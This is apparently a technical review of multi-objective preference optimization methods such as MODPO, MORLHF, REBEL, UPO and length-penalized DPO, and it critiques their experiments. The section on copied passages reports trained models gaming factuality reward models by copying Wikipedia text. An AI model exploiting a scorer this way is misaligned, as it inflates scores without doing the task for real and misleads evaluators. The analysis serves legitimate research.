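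## The first MODPO experiments on safety and long-form answers

Zhou and colleagues tested MODPO on two tasks in 2023 and revised the paper in 2024. The first task was to balance helpfulness against harmlessness on prompts that invite harmful answers. The second was to write paragraph-length answers from supplied Wikipedia passages while balancing overall quality against relevance, factual accuracy or completeness. MODPO matched or beat reinforcement learning on most measures using less than a third of the computing time, but automatic scorers produced all of those measures.

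### Safety data with two sets of labels

Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) built the safety dataset, *BeaverTails*, from red-team prompts, which people write to provoke harmful answers. Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model, wrote several answers to each prompt. Annotators checked each answer against 14 categories of harm and marked it safe or unsafe. They then ranked the answers to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, so each pair of answers has two labels, which can disagree.

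Helpfulness here means how well an answer addresses the request, even a harmful one. Ji and colleagues give the example of step-by-step instructions for making methamphetamine, which would count as both helpful and extremely harmful. On prompts like these, the helpfulness score partly measures willingness to comply. It shows little about how well a model answers ordinary questions or whether safety training makes it refuse them.

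The labels are also noisy. In the larger release of the dataset, annotators agreed on 62% of helpfulness comparisons and 61% of harmlessness comparisons, while random choices would agree about half the time.

Zhou and colleagues used a subset of 10,000 pairs. Helpfulness was the labelled objective and harmlessness the added one, and they report that swapping the two made little difference. Alpaca-7B wrote the answers in the pairs, and the reference model was a reproduction of Alpaca-7B, so it could plausibly give similar answers. They varied the weight on helpfulness from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2 and tried beta values of 0.1 and 0.5.

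They ran the experiment once with synthetic labels and once with the human ones. The rewards behind human labels are unknown, so nobody can directly measure how well a trained model does on them. For the synthetic version, they therefore used two public reward models, trained on the full BeaverTails data, to relabel every pair and later score the trained models' answers. These scores define what counts as good in this setting, so the comparison between methods doesn't depend on how well the reward models predict human choices.

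### The baselines

The main competitor was MORLHF, with PPO as the reinforcement learning algorithm.

DPO soups adapts the parameter averaging that Rame and colleagues proposed for reinforcement learning. It trains one model with DPO on the helpfulness labels and another on the harmlessness labels, then averages their parameters in proportion to the weights on the two objectives, so every weighting uses the same two training runs.

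DPO loss weighting trains on both sets of labels at once. It multiplies the DPO loss on the helpfulness labels by $w$ and the loss on the harmlessness labels by $1-w$. This resembles MODPO, but it leads to a different model, because it averages probabilities where MODPO averages rewards. If many labellers judge a pair, the weighted loss is lowest when

$$\sigma(G) = w\,\sigma(g_1) + (1-w)\,\sigma(g_2)$$

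In the drain example, answer A leads by 1 on helpfulness and trails by 3 on harmlessness. At equal weights, the right-hand side is the average of 0.73 and 0.05, or 0.39, which gives an implicit gap of −0.45, while MODPO's target is −1. If A trailed by 10 on harmlessness instead, MODPO's target would fall to −4.5, but the loss-weighting target would fall only to −0.55. A probability can't go below zero, so once nearly all labellers reject an answer as harmful, making it more harmful has almost no effect on the loss-weighting target.

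Best-of-$n$ samples $n$ answers to a prompt from the unchanged reference model, scores them with the learned reward models and returns the best one. The resulting distribution of answers has a KL divergence of $\log n - (n-1)/n$ from the reference model, and Zhou and colleagues used this formula to choose an $n$ that matched MODPO's divergence. At beta 0.5 they used 64 samples, which gives about 3.2 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms).

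At beta 0.1 the formula gave an impractically large number of samples per answer, so they stopped at 128, which moves best-of-$n$ about 3.9 nats from the reference model. Their models trained on human labels at that beta were about 15 nats away. Best-of-$n$ would need roughly nine million samples per answer to move that far, so it is at a large disadvantage in the comparison at beta 0.1.

At weights of 0 and 1, MODPO, DPO soups and loss weighting all reduce to ordinary DPO on one set of labels. Apart from random variation between runs, their results can differ only at the four weights in between.

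### Fronts from synthetic labels

With synthetic labels, MODPO produced a better front than DPO soups and loss weighting at both values of beta. The comparison with MORLHF was closer, with MODPO generally better on helpfulness and MORLHF slightly better on harmlessness. Zhou and colleagues suggest that harmlessness is easy for reinforcement learning because a model can achieve it by refusing, so PPO has little left to explore once it has sampled and rewarded a few refusals.

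They also compared each model's KL divergence from the reference model, since a method can often gain reward by diverging further. At beta 0.1, MODPO and MORLHF got about the same reward for a given divergence. At beta 0.5, MODPO's lead in reward was larger, but its models had diverged somewhat further. In theory, both methods have the same optimum for a given weight and beta, and so the same divergence. The difference suggests that at least one of them did not reach that optimum, or that their learned rewards had different scales.

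Zhou and colleagues generated the synthetic labels deterministically, making the higher-scoring answer in each pair the winner, however small its lead. They could instead have sampled each label, picking the higher-scoring answer with the probability that the Bradley-Terry model assigns to the reward gap.

MODPO can infer the size of the labelled gap only from disagreement among labels, and the deterministic rule leaves none. On the drain question, the rule would label answer A as better every time, even if A's lead were 0.01. Multiplying every helpfulness score by ten would leave the labels unchanged but would change which model is best at equal weights. The labels therefore don't contain enough information to identify the best model for a given weight, so the experiment can't test the claim that MODPO finds it.

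The experiments showed that MODPO produces a good range of trade-offs on new prompts. If the labels had been sampled rather than deterministic, the experimenters would also have known the correct implicit gap for every pair and could have checked the trained models against it. The comparison with MORLHF is still reasonable, because its reward models learned from the same deterministic labels.

The synthetic labels came from a deterministic rule and had no random noise, which also casts doubt on Zhou and colleagues' suggestion that loss weighting did worse partly because it learns both objectives at once from noisy preference data. Loss weighting more likely did worse because it ignores the size of the harm. When deterministic labels disagree on a pair, its target gap is $\log\big(w/(1-w)\big)$. At equal weights this gap is zero whether the harmful answer is mildly rude or lethal, while MODPO's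 margin still distinguishes the two.

The plotted fronts probably make every method look better than it is. The researchers evaluated each model every tenth of an epoch and plotted only the points on the front. Three epochs at six weights give up to 180 candidate models per method, so the plots show the best of many noisy measurements, taken on a test split of about 500 pairs. A method whose results fluctuate more is more likely to produce a point that looks good by chance.

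The selection also hides failures, because a model that did worse on both objectives than the model for a neighbouring weight would be missing from the plot. MODPO also depends on stopping training at a good moment. Choosing among checkpoints by their test scores finds that moment, but a developer without access to the true rewards could not choose this way.

### Human labels and GPT judges

For the version with human labels, Zhou and colleagues compared only MODPO and MORLHF, at beta 0.1. They measured how often each model's answer beat the reference model's answer to the same prompt. GPT-4 judged harmlessness, and an older model, GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003), judged helpfulness because GPT-4's content policy ruled out rating the helpfulness of answers to red-team prompts.

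MODPO's front was marginally better than MORLHF's when all the models were about 15 nats from the reference model. This test is the more realistic one because people supplied the labels and similar pairs can have opposite labels. But the small difference depends on two different judges. GPT-3.5 had instructions to disregard harm when it scored helpfulness, yet in its explanation of one printed example, it credited an answer for warning the user about the consequences of hitting a classmate. If it does this often, the two axes of the front are not fully separate. The study had no panel of human raters, which could have settled this question.

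The sample answers show the effect of the weight more clearly. When a user asked for the home address of the Secretary of State, the model trained at $w = 1$ gave what it presented as a home address. The model at $w = 0.4$ gave a public office address, which was a sensible compromise, and the model at $w = 0.1$ declined. But when a user asked how to sell drugs, the model at $w = 0.4$ first refused and then gave advice on how to succeed at it. Zhou and colleagues describe that answer as harmful.

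A weighted sum allows such compromises because enough helpfulness can make up for any finite amount of harm. Zhou and colleagues suggest other ways of combining objectives for future work, such as the piecewise reward in Llama 2, which uses only the safety score when an answer looks unsafe. Ji and colleagues had already used a constraint in their reinforcement learning, where the weight on harm rises for as long as the model's answers are unsafe on average. *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* later applied a similar idea to training on preference pairs, maximizing one objective while keeping the others above chosen minimums.

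### Long-form answers

The second task used QA-Feedback, a dataset of ambiguous factual questions with Wikipedia passages that contain the information needed to answer them. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) had T5-large, a much smaller language model, answer about 2,900 training questions. Annotators marked irrelevant or repetitive text, factual errors and missing information. Separately, they compared four answers to each question in pairs and chose the better overall answer in each pair.

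From these annotations, Wu and colleagues trained the following reward models:

| Reward model | Score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | +1 or −1 for each part of a sentence | 69.6% |
| Factuality | +1 or −1 for each sentence | 77.8% |
| Completeness | One continuous score per answer | 70.9% of pairs |
| Overall preference | One continuous score per answer | 57.2% of pairs |

Zhou and colleagues used overall preference as the labelled objective and took the margin from one of the first three reward models at a time. They first fine-tuned the language model, LLaMA-7B, on 1,000 example answers. They used weights of 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 1 on overall preference and set beta to 0.5.

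MODPO achieved a better Pareto front than MORLHF for all three added objectives, at about the same KL divergence. The gap was larger for relevance and factuality than for completeness. Zhou and colleagues think this is because the relevance and factuality reward models give scores in steps of +1 and −1, which may make PPO's gradients noisier. MODPO computes its margins once on fixed answers, so coarse scores affect it less.

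The same learned reward models supplied both the training signal and the final scores. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that this may bias the results, and they chose the larger beta to keep the trained models from exploiting the reward models. Best-of-12 scored significantly higher than the other methods because it picked answers using the same reward models that then scored them, so the researchers moved it to an appendix.

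Between MODPO and MORLHF, though, the bias should favour MORLHF, because it trained directly against both scorers. MODPO used only one of them, for its margins, and never used the overall-preference model that also graded it. MODPO still won, which is fairly good evidence that it optimizes these scores well.

It is less clear whether the scores track quality. Wu and colleagues didn't use their reward models to grade ChatGPT, because models trained on T5-large's answers might not generalize to it. The same concern applies to LLaMA-7B, particularly after training has changed how it writes. The overall-preference scores are the most doubtful, because Wu and colleagues' model for them was right on only 57% of pairs. They attribute this to how subjective overall comparisons of long answers are. That model was not public, so Zhou and colleagues had to train a replacement, using the same kind of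 labels. They report that giving relevance, factuality or completeness more weight lowered overall preference only slightly, and take this as evidence of reliable customization, but a scorer that can barely tell good answers from bad ones would give the same result.

### Copied passages

At low weights on overall preference, some models learned to copy the source passages. Asked when Toronto hosted baseball's All-Star Game, a model trained at $w = 0.1$ with factuality as the added objective gave the answer, 1991, then kept copying the Wikipedia passage until it broke off in the middle of a name. The model at $w = 1$ also copied, but stopped after three sentences. With completeness as the added objective, a model answered a question about the best rushing quarterback with average attendance figures for professional football, copied from the first passage.

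Zhou and colleagues describe copying as a shortcut that prevents both invented facts and missing information. Wu and colleagues had already seen it with reinforcement learning. When they removed the relevance reward, the average answer length grew from about 102 to 179, and much of the added text came from the passages. They also found that the factuality model made many of its mistakes on heavily paraphrased sentences, so copying is the safest way to get a high score from it.

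Zhou and colleagues probably made this worse by adding up the factuality model's scores over the whole answer, so that ten correct sentences score 10 points while a correct one-sentence answer scores 1. In Wu and colleagues' tests, the factuality model found no error in about 75% of the sentences that the fine-tuned T5-large wrote. At that rate, each extra sentence adds half a point on average, and a copied sentence should add close to a full point. For relevance, the corresponding share was 51%, so extra text adds almost nothing to that score. This fits the sample answers, which became shorter when relevance had more weight. Averaging the factuality scores would have removed the direct reward for length, though copying would still have scored well.

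A high factuality score also doesn't guarantee a correct answer. One question was how many Indian states were under the Congress party. According to the passage, India has 29 states and 7 union territories, and the alliance led by Congress is in power in 3 states and 1 territory. At $w = 1$ the model answered that Congress held 28 states. At $w = 0.1$ it answered 29 states and 7 union territories. Zhou and colleagues present the second answer as less hallucinated because its count of India's states matches the passage, but it is just as wrong as an answer to the question.

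These failures come from the added reward, so a better optimizer wouldn't fix them. At $w = 0.1$, the margin reward model's score has nine times the weight of overall preference. In later runs with three objectives, Zhou and colleagues dropped completeness from one combination because a model could satisfy both completeness and factuality by copying.

### Computing time

Training one safety model took 4.0 GPU hours with MODPO and 13.8 with MORLHF. For long-form answers, the figures were 9.4 and 34.0. MORLHF took about three and a half times as many GPU hours per model on both tasks. Zhou and colleagues used eight A100 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each. If a safety run used all eight, it would take about half an hour with MODPO and an hour and three quarters with MORLHF.

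These figures exclude the GPU time for training reward models, which a developer trains once for all the weights. This somewhat favours MORLHF, which needs two reward models where MODPO needs one. In the safety experiments, the DPO run that produced MODPO's margin reward model also supplied the finished model for $w = 0$. If that run used about as many GPU hours as each of the others, MODPO's whole front of six models took about 24 GPU hours, compared with 83 for MORLHF, excluding MORLHF's reward models.

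DPO soups would need only the two endpoint models, which would take about 8 GPU hours to train by the same estimate, and could then produce any weighting by averaging them. Its front was worse, but a developer who wants many weightings might accept that. MORLHF would probably also need less compute with a newer algorithm that has no critic than with PPO.

All of these models were LLaMA-7B or Alpaca-7B with LoRA adapters, and they are small and weak by 2026 standards. Larger models might copy less or refuse more selectively, and the ranking of methods could change. The safety task is easier for outsiders to repeat than the long-form task, because the code that Zhou and colleagues published includes a script for safety but replaces the long-form task with a simpler summarization experiment that penalizes length. A 2026 rerun used PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset closely related to BeaverTails.

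## Training on reward models alone by randomising the preference labels

MODPO needs preference labels for at least one objective. A developer who wants relevant, factual and complete answers may have a reward model for each quality but no labels showing which of two answers is better. Zhou and colleagues cover this case in an appendix. They pair responses from the reference model, pick each winner at random, and train with the MODPO loss, with every real objective in the margin.

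### How random labels turn the loss into a regression

A labeller who flips a coin picks each response with probability one half. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the two responses then have equal reward, so the reward implied by these labels depends only on the prompt and has no effect on which model is optimal. The Bradley-Terry assumption holds exactly for these random labels, although it is only an approximation for human labellers.

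Take two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ in a fixed order, whichever one the coin favours. Let $G$ be the implicit gap between them, $R$ the gap in the combined reward, and $z = G - R$. Zhou and colleagues give the random objective a weight of 1, so the loss is $-\log\sigma(z)$ if the coin picks $y_1$. If it picks $y_2$, both gaps change sign and the loss is $-\log\sigma(-z)$. Since $\sigma(z)\,\sigma(-z) = 1/(2\cosh(z/2))^2$, the average of the two is

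$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[-\log\sigma(z) - \log\sigma(-z)\big] = \log\!\big(2\cosh(z/2)\big) \approx \log 2 + \frac{z^2}{8}$$

The average loss is smallest at $z = 0$, where the implicit gap equals the reward gap. Training on random labels therefore regresses the implicit gap on the reward gap. The loss behaves like squared error near the target but grows only as $|z|/2$ far from it, which limits the influence of any one badly fitted pair.

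In the drain example, answer A scores 1 lower than answer B in combined reward at equal weights. Suppose reward models supply both scores. At the start of training $G = 0$ and $R = -1$, so $z = 1$. The pair pushes the model towards A with a weight of 0.27 when the coin flip labels A as preferred, and towards B with a weight of 0.73 when it labels B as preferred. The model moves towards B until the implicit gap reaches −1, where both weights are 0.5.

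The weight on the random objective does not affect this target. With a weight of $c$ instead of 1, the average loss is $\log(2\cosh(z/2c))$, which is still smallest at $z = 0$. A small $c$ makes the loss behave like absolute error, and a large $c$ makes it behave like squared error. This difference matters only when the network cannot fit every pair and has to trade off errors between them.

### One coin flip per pair

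The average over the two labels describes training only if each pair can get either label. If a developer randomly labels each pair once and keeps that label, a flexible network can memorize the labels. The implicit reward gaps then grow without bound, as they do with single human labels, but in random directions. Zhou and colleagues describe creating a random preference dataset, which suggests that they labeled each pair once. If so, their training depended on generalization across similar pairs and on stopping early enough.

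A training loss clearly below $\log 2$, or about 0.693, is a warning sign. It means the model is learning the coin flips, because the expected loss can't fall below $\log 2$ with fresh flips. Training accuracy doesn't help, because a model that has reached its target classifies the labels correctly half the time.

Drawing fresh random labels avoids memorization but still adds noise. The two possible pushes on a pair always differ by 1, so their standard deviation is 0.5 whatever the rewards. In the drain example, the average push at the start is 0.23, and it would reach twice its standard error only after about 19 similar pairs. Even at the target, every random label pushes the model one way or the other with a weight of 0.5.

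A developer can remove this noise by evaluating $\log(2\cosh(z/2))$ directly, which takes almost no extra computation because both labels use the same log-probabilities. The method then uses no labels. Random labels can show that existing MODPO code handles this case, but there seems to be little reason to prefer them to the regression they approximate.

### Regression on reward differences

Zhou and colleagues describe their random-label loss as a variant of two regression methods from 2024. One is the distillation method of Fisch and colleagues, which minimizes $(G - R)^2$ over unlabelled pairs. Fisch and colleagues prove that the result is the exact RLHF optimum if the reward is finite and the pairs cover every possible response to every prompt. The reward need not come from a Bradley-Terry model.

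*REBEL* (Gao, Chang and colleagues, 2024) uses the same squared loss within reinforcement learning. In each round, the current model generates new pairs of responses, a reward model scores them, and the regression fits the change in log-probabilities since the previous round. The anchor is therefore the previous model instead of a fixed reference model. If each round solves its regression exactly and the reward stays the same, ten rounds move the model as far as one round with a tenth of the beta.

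The REBEL paper's summarization experiments test how much it helps to use the size of the reward gap. They compare REBEL with a version of DPO that also generated new pairs each round but used the reward model only to pick the winner. With 2.8-billion-parameter models, GPT-4 preferred REBEL's summaries to human-written ones 70.2% of the time, compared with 63.1% for this version of DPO and 67.4% for PPO. With 1.4-billion-parameter models, the figures were 55.1%, 47.2% and 51.7% respectively. REBEL's models had moved slightly further from the reference model, which may explain part of the gain.

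A second experiment is closer to random-label MODPO, because all the responses came from the starting model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Gao and colleagues trained REBEL for one round and DPO on the same pairs. REBEL scored 48.3% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general instructions, and DPO scored 44.9%. On the harder Arena-Hard prompts, REBEL scored 34.5 and DPO scored 34.0. Two more rounds of REBEL raised its AlpacaEval score to 49.7% but lowered its Arena-Hard score to 30.0, a drop the researchers suspect was due to overfitting.

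*Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares squared error with a backward KL loss to see which works better. The backward KL loss turns the implicit reward gap and the reward model's gap into Bradley-Terry probabilities before comparing them. On average, it has the same effect as drawing labels from the reward model and running DPO on them. The table shows how strongly each loss raises the implicit gap on a single pair, with the squared loss defined as half the squared error.

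| Implicit gap | Reward gap | Random labels, average | Squared error | Backward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.23 | 1 | 0.23 |
| 0 | 10 | 0.50 | 10 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.49 | 5 | 0.007 |

Random labels and backward KL start out the same, but backward KL almost stops updating the model once both gaps imply near-certain preferences. Putting the reward in the margin therefore preserves the difference between a bad answer and a disastrous one, which is mostly lost when the reward is used to choose the labels. Preserving this difference may not always help, since a reward model's largest gaps could also be its least reliable. Sun and colleagues report that an online version of the backward KL loss outperformed existing algorithms in experiments that used a large reward model in place of a human judge.

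They also show that squared-error regression on newly generated responses can have exactly the same gradient as RLOO, a reinforcement learning algorithm without a critic. So whether such a method counts as reinforcement learning depends mainly on where the responses come from.

*Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (Sahu and Wells, 2025) extends REBEL to guard against a shift in preferences between training and use, and analyses how much data regression needs. With linear rewards, a matching class of language models and good data coverage, the squared error in the parameters shrinks in proportion to $d/n$, for $d$ features and $n$ samples. Robust versions of DPO achieve the same rate but with worse constants, because the logistic curve flattens exponentially as reward gaps grow. The random-label loss should avoid this problem near its target, where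 its curvature is 1/4 whatever the reward gap. In tests with several objectives, Sahu and Wells report that their method outperformed earlier ones on mixtures of preferences absent from training.

All these methods use pairs to cancel the partition function $Z(x)$, but a developer with numerical rewards can also train on single responses. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) replaces each reward with its quantile among the reference model's responses to the same prompt. If there are no ties, these quantiles are uniform between 0 and 1, which gives $Z = \beta(e^{1/\beta} - 1)$. With $\beta = 0.1$, training should make the best response about ten times as likely as under the reference model, and the median one about a fifteenth as likely. However, quantiles discard the size of reward differences. *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization*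 (2026) examines a cruder method, which replaces the partition term with the average reward. The average is never higher than the true term, so the targets are somewhat too high, and the paper finds that the approximation acts as an extra regularizer.

### Three objectives on QA-Feedback

Zhou and colleagues used random labels in one of their two experiments with three objectives. Both experiments used the question-answering task from their earlier tests, and each objective's weight could be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Ten combinations of these weights sum to one. Three put all the weight on one objective and six split it between two, so only the equal weighting tests all three at once.

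The random-label experiment combined reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness in the margin. The researchers reused the existing overall-preference pairs and randomized their labels. The derivation assumes that the reference model generated the answers, but these came from T5-large, and the model being trained was LLaMA-7B. The regression target is still correct for each pair, but the pairs may cover LLaMA's own answers poorly.

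The other experiment dropped completeness because of the copying problem and used the real labels for overall preference instead. Four of its ten settings give overall preference a weight of zero, which makes the ordinary MODPO loss undefined. Random labels would make training possible in those settings, but the description of the experiment mentions only the ordinary loss.

MODPO's front dominated MORLHF's in both experiments, and Zhou and colleagues describe the lead with real labels as large. They plot the fronts in three dimensions but give no summary measure, so the size of the lead is hard to judge.

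The random-label comparison is fairer than the earlier two-objective ones in one respect, since both methods trained on the same three reward models that later scored them. It is decent evidence that training on fixed pairs can raise these scores at least as well as PPO. It doesn't show whether random labels work as well as real ones, because the random-label and real-label experiments had different objectives. The researchers also didn't run a squared-error regression on the same pairs, which would have shown whether randomising the labels made the results worse.

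### Keeping the added rewards out of the margin

Badrinath, Agarwal and Xu (2024), in *Unified Preference Optimization*, argue against using a margin at all. They point out that MODPO's gradient on a pair approaches zero when the loser has a much higher added reward, and conclude that MODPO then cannot train the model. The objection is fair when every pair has one label and no similar pair has the opposite one. It fails for random labels, because they make the higher-reward response the winner half the time, and the gradient on those pairs has a weight close to one.

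Their method, Unified Preference Optimization (UPO), leaves the preference loss alone and adds a separate term for the other rewards. Training maximizes

$$L_{\text{pref}}(\theta) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\exp\!\big(\tfrac{\alpha}{\beta} A(x,y)\big)\, \log \pi_\theta(y|x)\Big], \qquad A(x,y) = R(x,y) - V(x)$$

Here $R(x,y)$ is the combined added reward of one response, and $V(x)$ is a baseline that a small network learns for each prompt. The difference $A$ is the advantage. The added term is ordinary supervised fine-tuning with more weight on high-advantage responses, so it works on single responses. For the preference term, the researchers mostly use KTO, which learns from individual responses marked as good or bad.

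If the data come from the reference model, the optimum of UPO's added term alone is the reference model's probabilities multiplied by $\exp(\alpha R/\beta)$ and normalised. Random-label MODPO has a target of the same form. With real preference labels, MODPO gives each pair one target that combines all the rewards, whereas UPO sums two losses with different optima, and $\gamma$ determines the compromise between them.

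The exponential weight is always positive, so the added term pushes up the probability of every response in the dataset, including the toxic ones. With $\alpha = \beta$, a response with an advantage of 0.5 gets a weight of 1.65 and one with an advantage of −0.5 gets 0.61. The worse response loses probability only if others gain more. *Relative Score Policy Optimization for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) identifies a related weakness in standard advantage weighting, which keeps pushing up a good response however likely it already is. Regression avoids this because it stops pushing once the response reaches its target.

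Badrinath and colleagues tested UPO on five models with 1.4 to 13 billion parameters. They added rewards for low toxicity, as measured by a classifier, and for a reading level suitable for schoolchildren. The table gives averages over the five models. Wins are the share of answers that GPT-4 preferred to the dataset's chosen answer. Violations are the share of safety categories in which the model's answer was less safe than the dataset's chosen answer, on the most unsafe tenth of prompts.

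| Method | Wins | Safety violations | Readability reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 29.4% | 36.2% | 0.49 |
| DPO | 22.4% | 50.2% | 0.31 |
| MODPO | 22.1% | 46.8% | 0.32 |
| KTO | 20.2% | 45.7% | 0.27 |
| UPO | 32.3% | 28.2% | 0.51 |

UPO beat MODPO on every measure, but the reason is less clear than Badrinath and colleagues suggest. MODPO's results were close to DPO's, so the margin apparently had little effect. Fewer than 5% of the training responses were unsafe, so most pairs had nearly equal safety scores, and readability had only 5% of the added weight. Most margins were therefore probably close to zero, whichever response had won.

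DPO and KTO also did worse on all three measures than the supervised model they started from. On the smaller models, their answers were often more than five times as long as the supervised model's. UPO's readability was about the same as the supervised model's, so much of its lead may come from the fine-tuning term, which keeps the model close to the text in the dataset. The fall in safety violations from 36.2% to 28.2% is better evidence that the reward weighting itself works.

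### Training without human labels

When the labels are real, people's choices directly determine the labelled objective's share of the target. Random labels carry no information about preferences, so they cannot offset errors in the reward models, which enter the target in proportion to each model's weight. The developer also needs a reward model for every objective, one more than ordinary MODPO requires.

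Losing the human preference labels matters more for some objectives than for others. A formula for reading level defines its objective exactly, so human comparisons would add little. They would add more for factuality, because the classifier only approximates what annotators would mark as false. If preference labels exist, training a reward model on them first need not be worse than using them directly, since distillation did about as well as DPO on unbiased data.

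Fisch and colleagues also protect somewhat against a poor reward model by training several. At each step, they fit the language model to whichever reward model it already matches best, with a penalty for moving away from the reference model. In their summarisation tests, they gave five reward models different biases about length. When the training labels favoured short summaries, this ensemble generally did better than any method with a single reward model. The ensemble can help only if at least one of its reward models is reasonably good.

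Training without labels makes data easy to obtain, since any prompt can be used. However, Sun and colleagues found that training on real user prompts gave higher rewards on other real prompts than training on synthetic prompts did.

A developer with a reward model for every objective could also score new responses during training, as REBEL does. Badrinath and colleagues estimate that such methods need more than three times as much computation as DPO. Training on fixed pairs needs less, but the pairs can miss the responses that matter most. Gao and colleagues prove that REBEL can compete with any model whose responses the training data cover, though the guarantee weakens as coverage gets worse. When beta is 0.1, a response whose reward is 1 above $\beta \log Z(x)$ should become about 22,000 times as likely as under the reference model. If such a response was rare to begin with, a few samples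 from the reference model will almost never include it.

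## Response length as the added objective

Response length is the simplest objective to put in the margin. A program can count tokens, so the margin needs no reward model and is exact for every pair. Penalizing length is also useful in practice because models tend to ramble after DPO. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) measured this on two datasets in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. In Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (HH) dialogues, winners average 80 tokens and losers 76. In TL;DR, a set of Reddit posts with short summaries, the averages are 38 and 35. After DPO on these nearly balanced pairs, models wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data.

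### From a length penalty to the MODPO loss

Park and colleagues subtract a penalty from the reward in the usual RLHF objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y) - \alpha |y|\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens and $\alpha$ (alpha) is the price of one token in units of reward. At $\alpha = 0.01$, 100 extra tokens cost as much as a reward gap of 1. The closed-form optimum applies to this penalized reward as to any other, and rearranging it gives

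$$r(x,y) = s_{\pi^*}(x,y) + \beta \log Z(x) + \alpha |y|$$

Labellers choose according to $r$, without the penalty, so $r$ goes into the Bradley-Terry formula. The partition function cancels as before, which leaves

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(G_\theta + \alpha\,(|y^+| - |y^-|)\big)\Big]$$

The plus sign is correct even though it makes the loss lower when the winner is longer, because the lengths are fixed during training and the model can't reduce its loss by changing them. The term accounts for part of the label in advance, so the implicit gap has to account for less of it.

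The signs also match MODPO's. Let the added reward be minus the length, $r_2 = -|y|$. The margin is then $m = -(1-w)(|y^+| - |y^-|)$, and subtracting it gives

$$\frac{G_\theta - m}{w} = \frac{G_\theta}{w} + \frac{1-w}{w}\,\big(|y^+| - |y^-|\big)$$

This is the length-penalized loss with $\alpha = (1-w)/w$ and with $\beta/w$ in place of $\beta$. An $\alpha$ of 0.01 corresponds to a weight $w$ of about 0.99 on the labelled objective if the added reward measures length in tokens, and to 0.5 if it measures length in hundreds of tokens.

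Park and colleagues note that Zhou and colleagues had arrived at a similar objective with a mixture of reward models. Zhou and colleagues, in turn, present the summarization script in their MODPO code as a reproduction of Park and colleagues' length-penalty experiments.

### A winner that is 100 tokens longer

Suppose a prompt asks how long to boil an egg. Answer B gives the time, and answer A gives the time plus 100 tokens about saucepans and altitude. If 82% of labellers choose A, the labelled gap between A and B is 1.5.

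At $\alpha = 0.01$, the length term is +1 when a labeller prefers A. The implicit gap is zero at the start of training, so the gradient weight on that label is $\sigma(-1)$, or 0.27, compared with 0.50 under DPO. When a labeller prefers B, the term is −1 and the weight is 0.73. The target implicit gap falls from 1.5 to $1.5 - 1 = 0.5$. With beta at 0.1, training should raise the model's odds of giving A rather than B by a factor of about 150, compared with more than three million under DPO.

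| $\alpha$ | Length term if A wins | Gradient weight if A wins | Gradient weight if B wins | Target implicit gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | +1.5 |
| 0.005 | +0.5 | 0.38 | 0.62 | +1.0 |
| 0.01 | +1 | 0.27 | 0.73 | +0.5 |
| 0.02 | +2 | 0.12 | 0.88 | −0.5 |
| 0.05 | +5 | 0.007 | 0.993 | −3.5 |

As with any margin, these targets assume that similar pairs have opposite labels. Otherwise the penalty mainly affects the order in which the model learns the examples, and Park and colleagues describe it as a per-example learning rate.

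### Shorter answers at a smaller beta

Park and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on HH and TL;DR with betas of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05. They used alphas of 0.005 and 0.01 on HH. For TL;DR, the main text gives alphas of 0.2 and 0.5 in one place, but the appendix gives 0.02 and 0.05, which are much more plausible. GPT-4 compared each model's answers on 256 test prompts with the dataset's preferred answers.

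Without the length penalty, a smaller beta produced longer answers, but with it, average lengths stayed close to those of the supervised model. At a given beta, the win rate with the penalty was slightly higher on HH and slightly lower on TL;DR, but neither difference was significant. Since GPT-4 tends to favour long answers, a similar win rate with much shorter ones is a good result.

The main reported result is a win rate up to 20% higher at the same length. It comes from comparing penalized models at small betas with ordinary DPO at beta 0.5, which happened to produce answers of similar length. The penalized models had also moved further from the reference model. So part of the gain comes from the smaller beta, and the penalty contributed by making that beta usable without the extra text.

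A longer run on HH gives more direct evidence, because both models had a beta of 0.1. Ordinary DPO reached its best win rate within the first tenth of an epoch, by which time its answers had almost doubled in length. The penalized model improved throughout two epochs. It finished with a higher win rate than ordinary DPO, answers almost half as long and less than 40% of the KL divergence.

Length explained little of the variance in implicit reward on the dataset's own responses, but it explained 30% to 46% on answers that the trained models generated, even with the penalty. Park and colleagues take this as evidence that DPO exploits length outside its training data. Some of the correlation is probably automatic, though. When a model generates text, its log-ratio to the reference model is on average positive at each token, so the total tends to grow with length even if the model has no bias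 toward long answers.

An exact count on the training pairs therefore doesn't guarantee the right length on new answers. Iterative training, which repeats preference optimization in rounds, might help, but the reported results are mixed. According to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a model trained with an iterative version of the length penalty reached a 50.5% length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 Preview on AlpacaEval 2.0. This measure adjusts for the judge's preference for longer answers. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) added the penalty to iterative DPO and found only a limited reduction in length.

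### Choosing alpha

The right alpha depends on how much response lengths vary. In HH, lengths have a standard deviation of about 74 tokens, so two unrelated responses would typically differ by about 104 tokens, and an alpha of 0.01 turns that into a term of about 1. In TL;DR, the standard deviation is 14 tokens and the typical difference is about 19, so an alpha of 0.05 also gives a term of about 1. Answers to the same prompt probably differ less than this, but the calculation still explains why TL;DR, with its short summaries, needed an alpha five times as large. It also suggests that dividing 1 by the typical length difference gives a first guess at alpha before any training.

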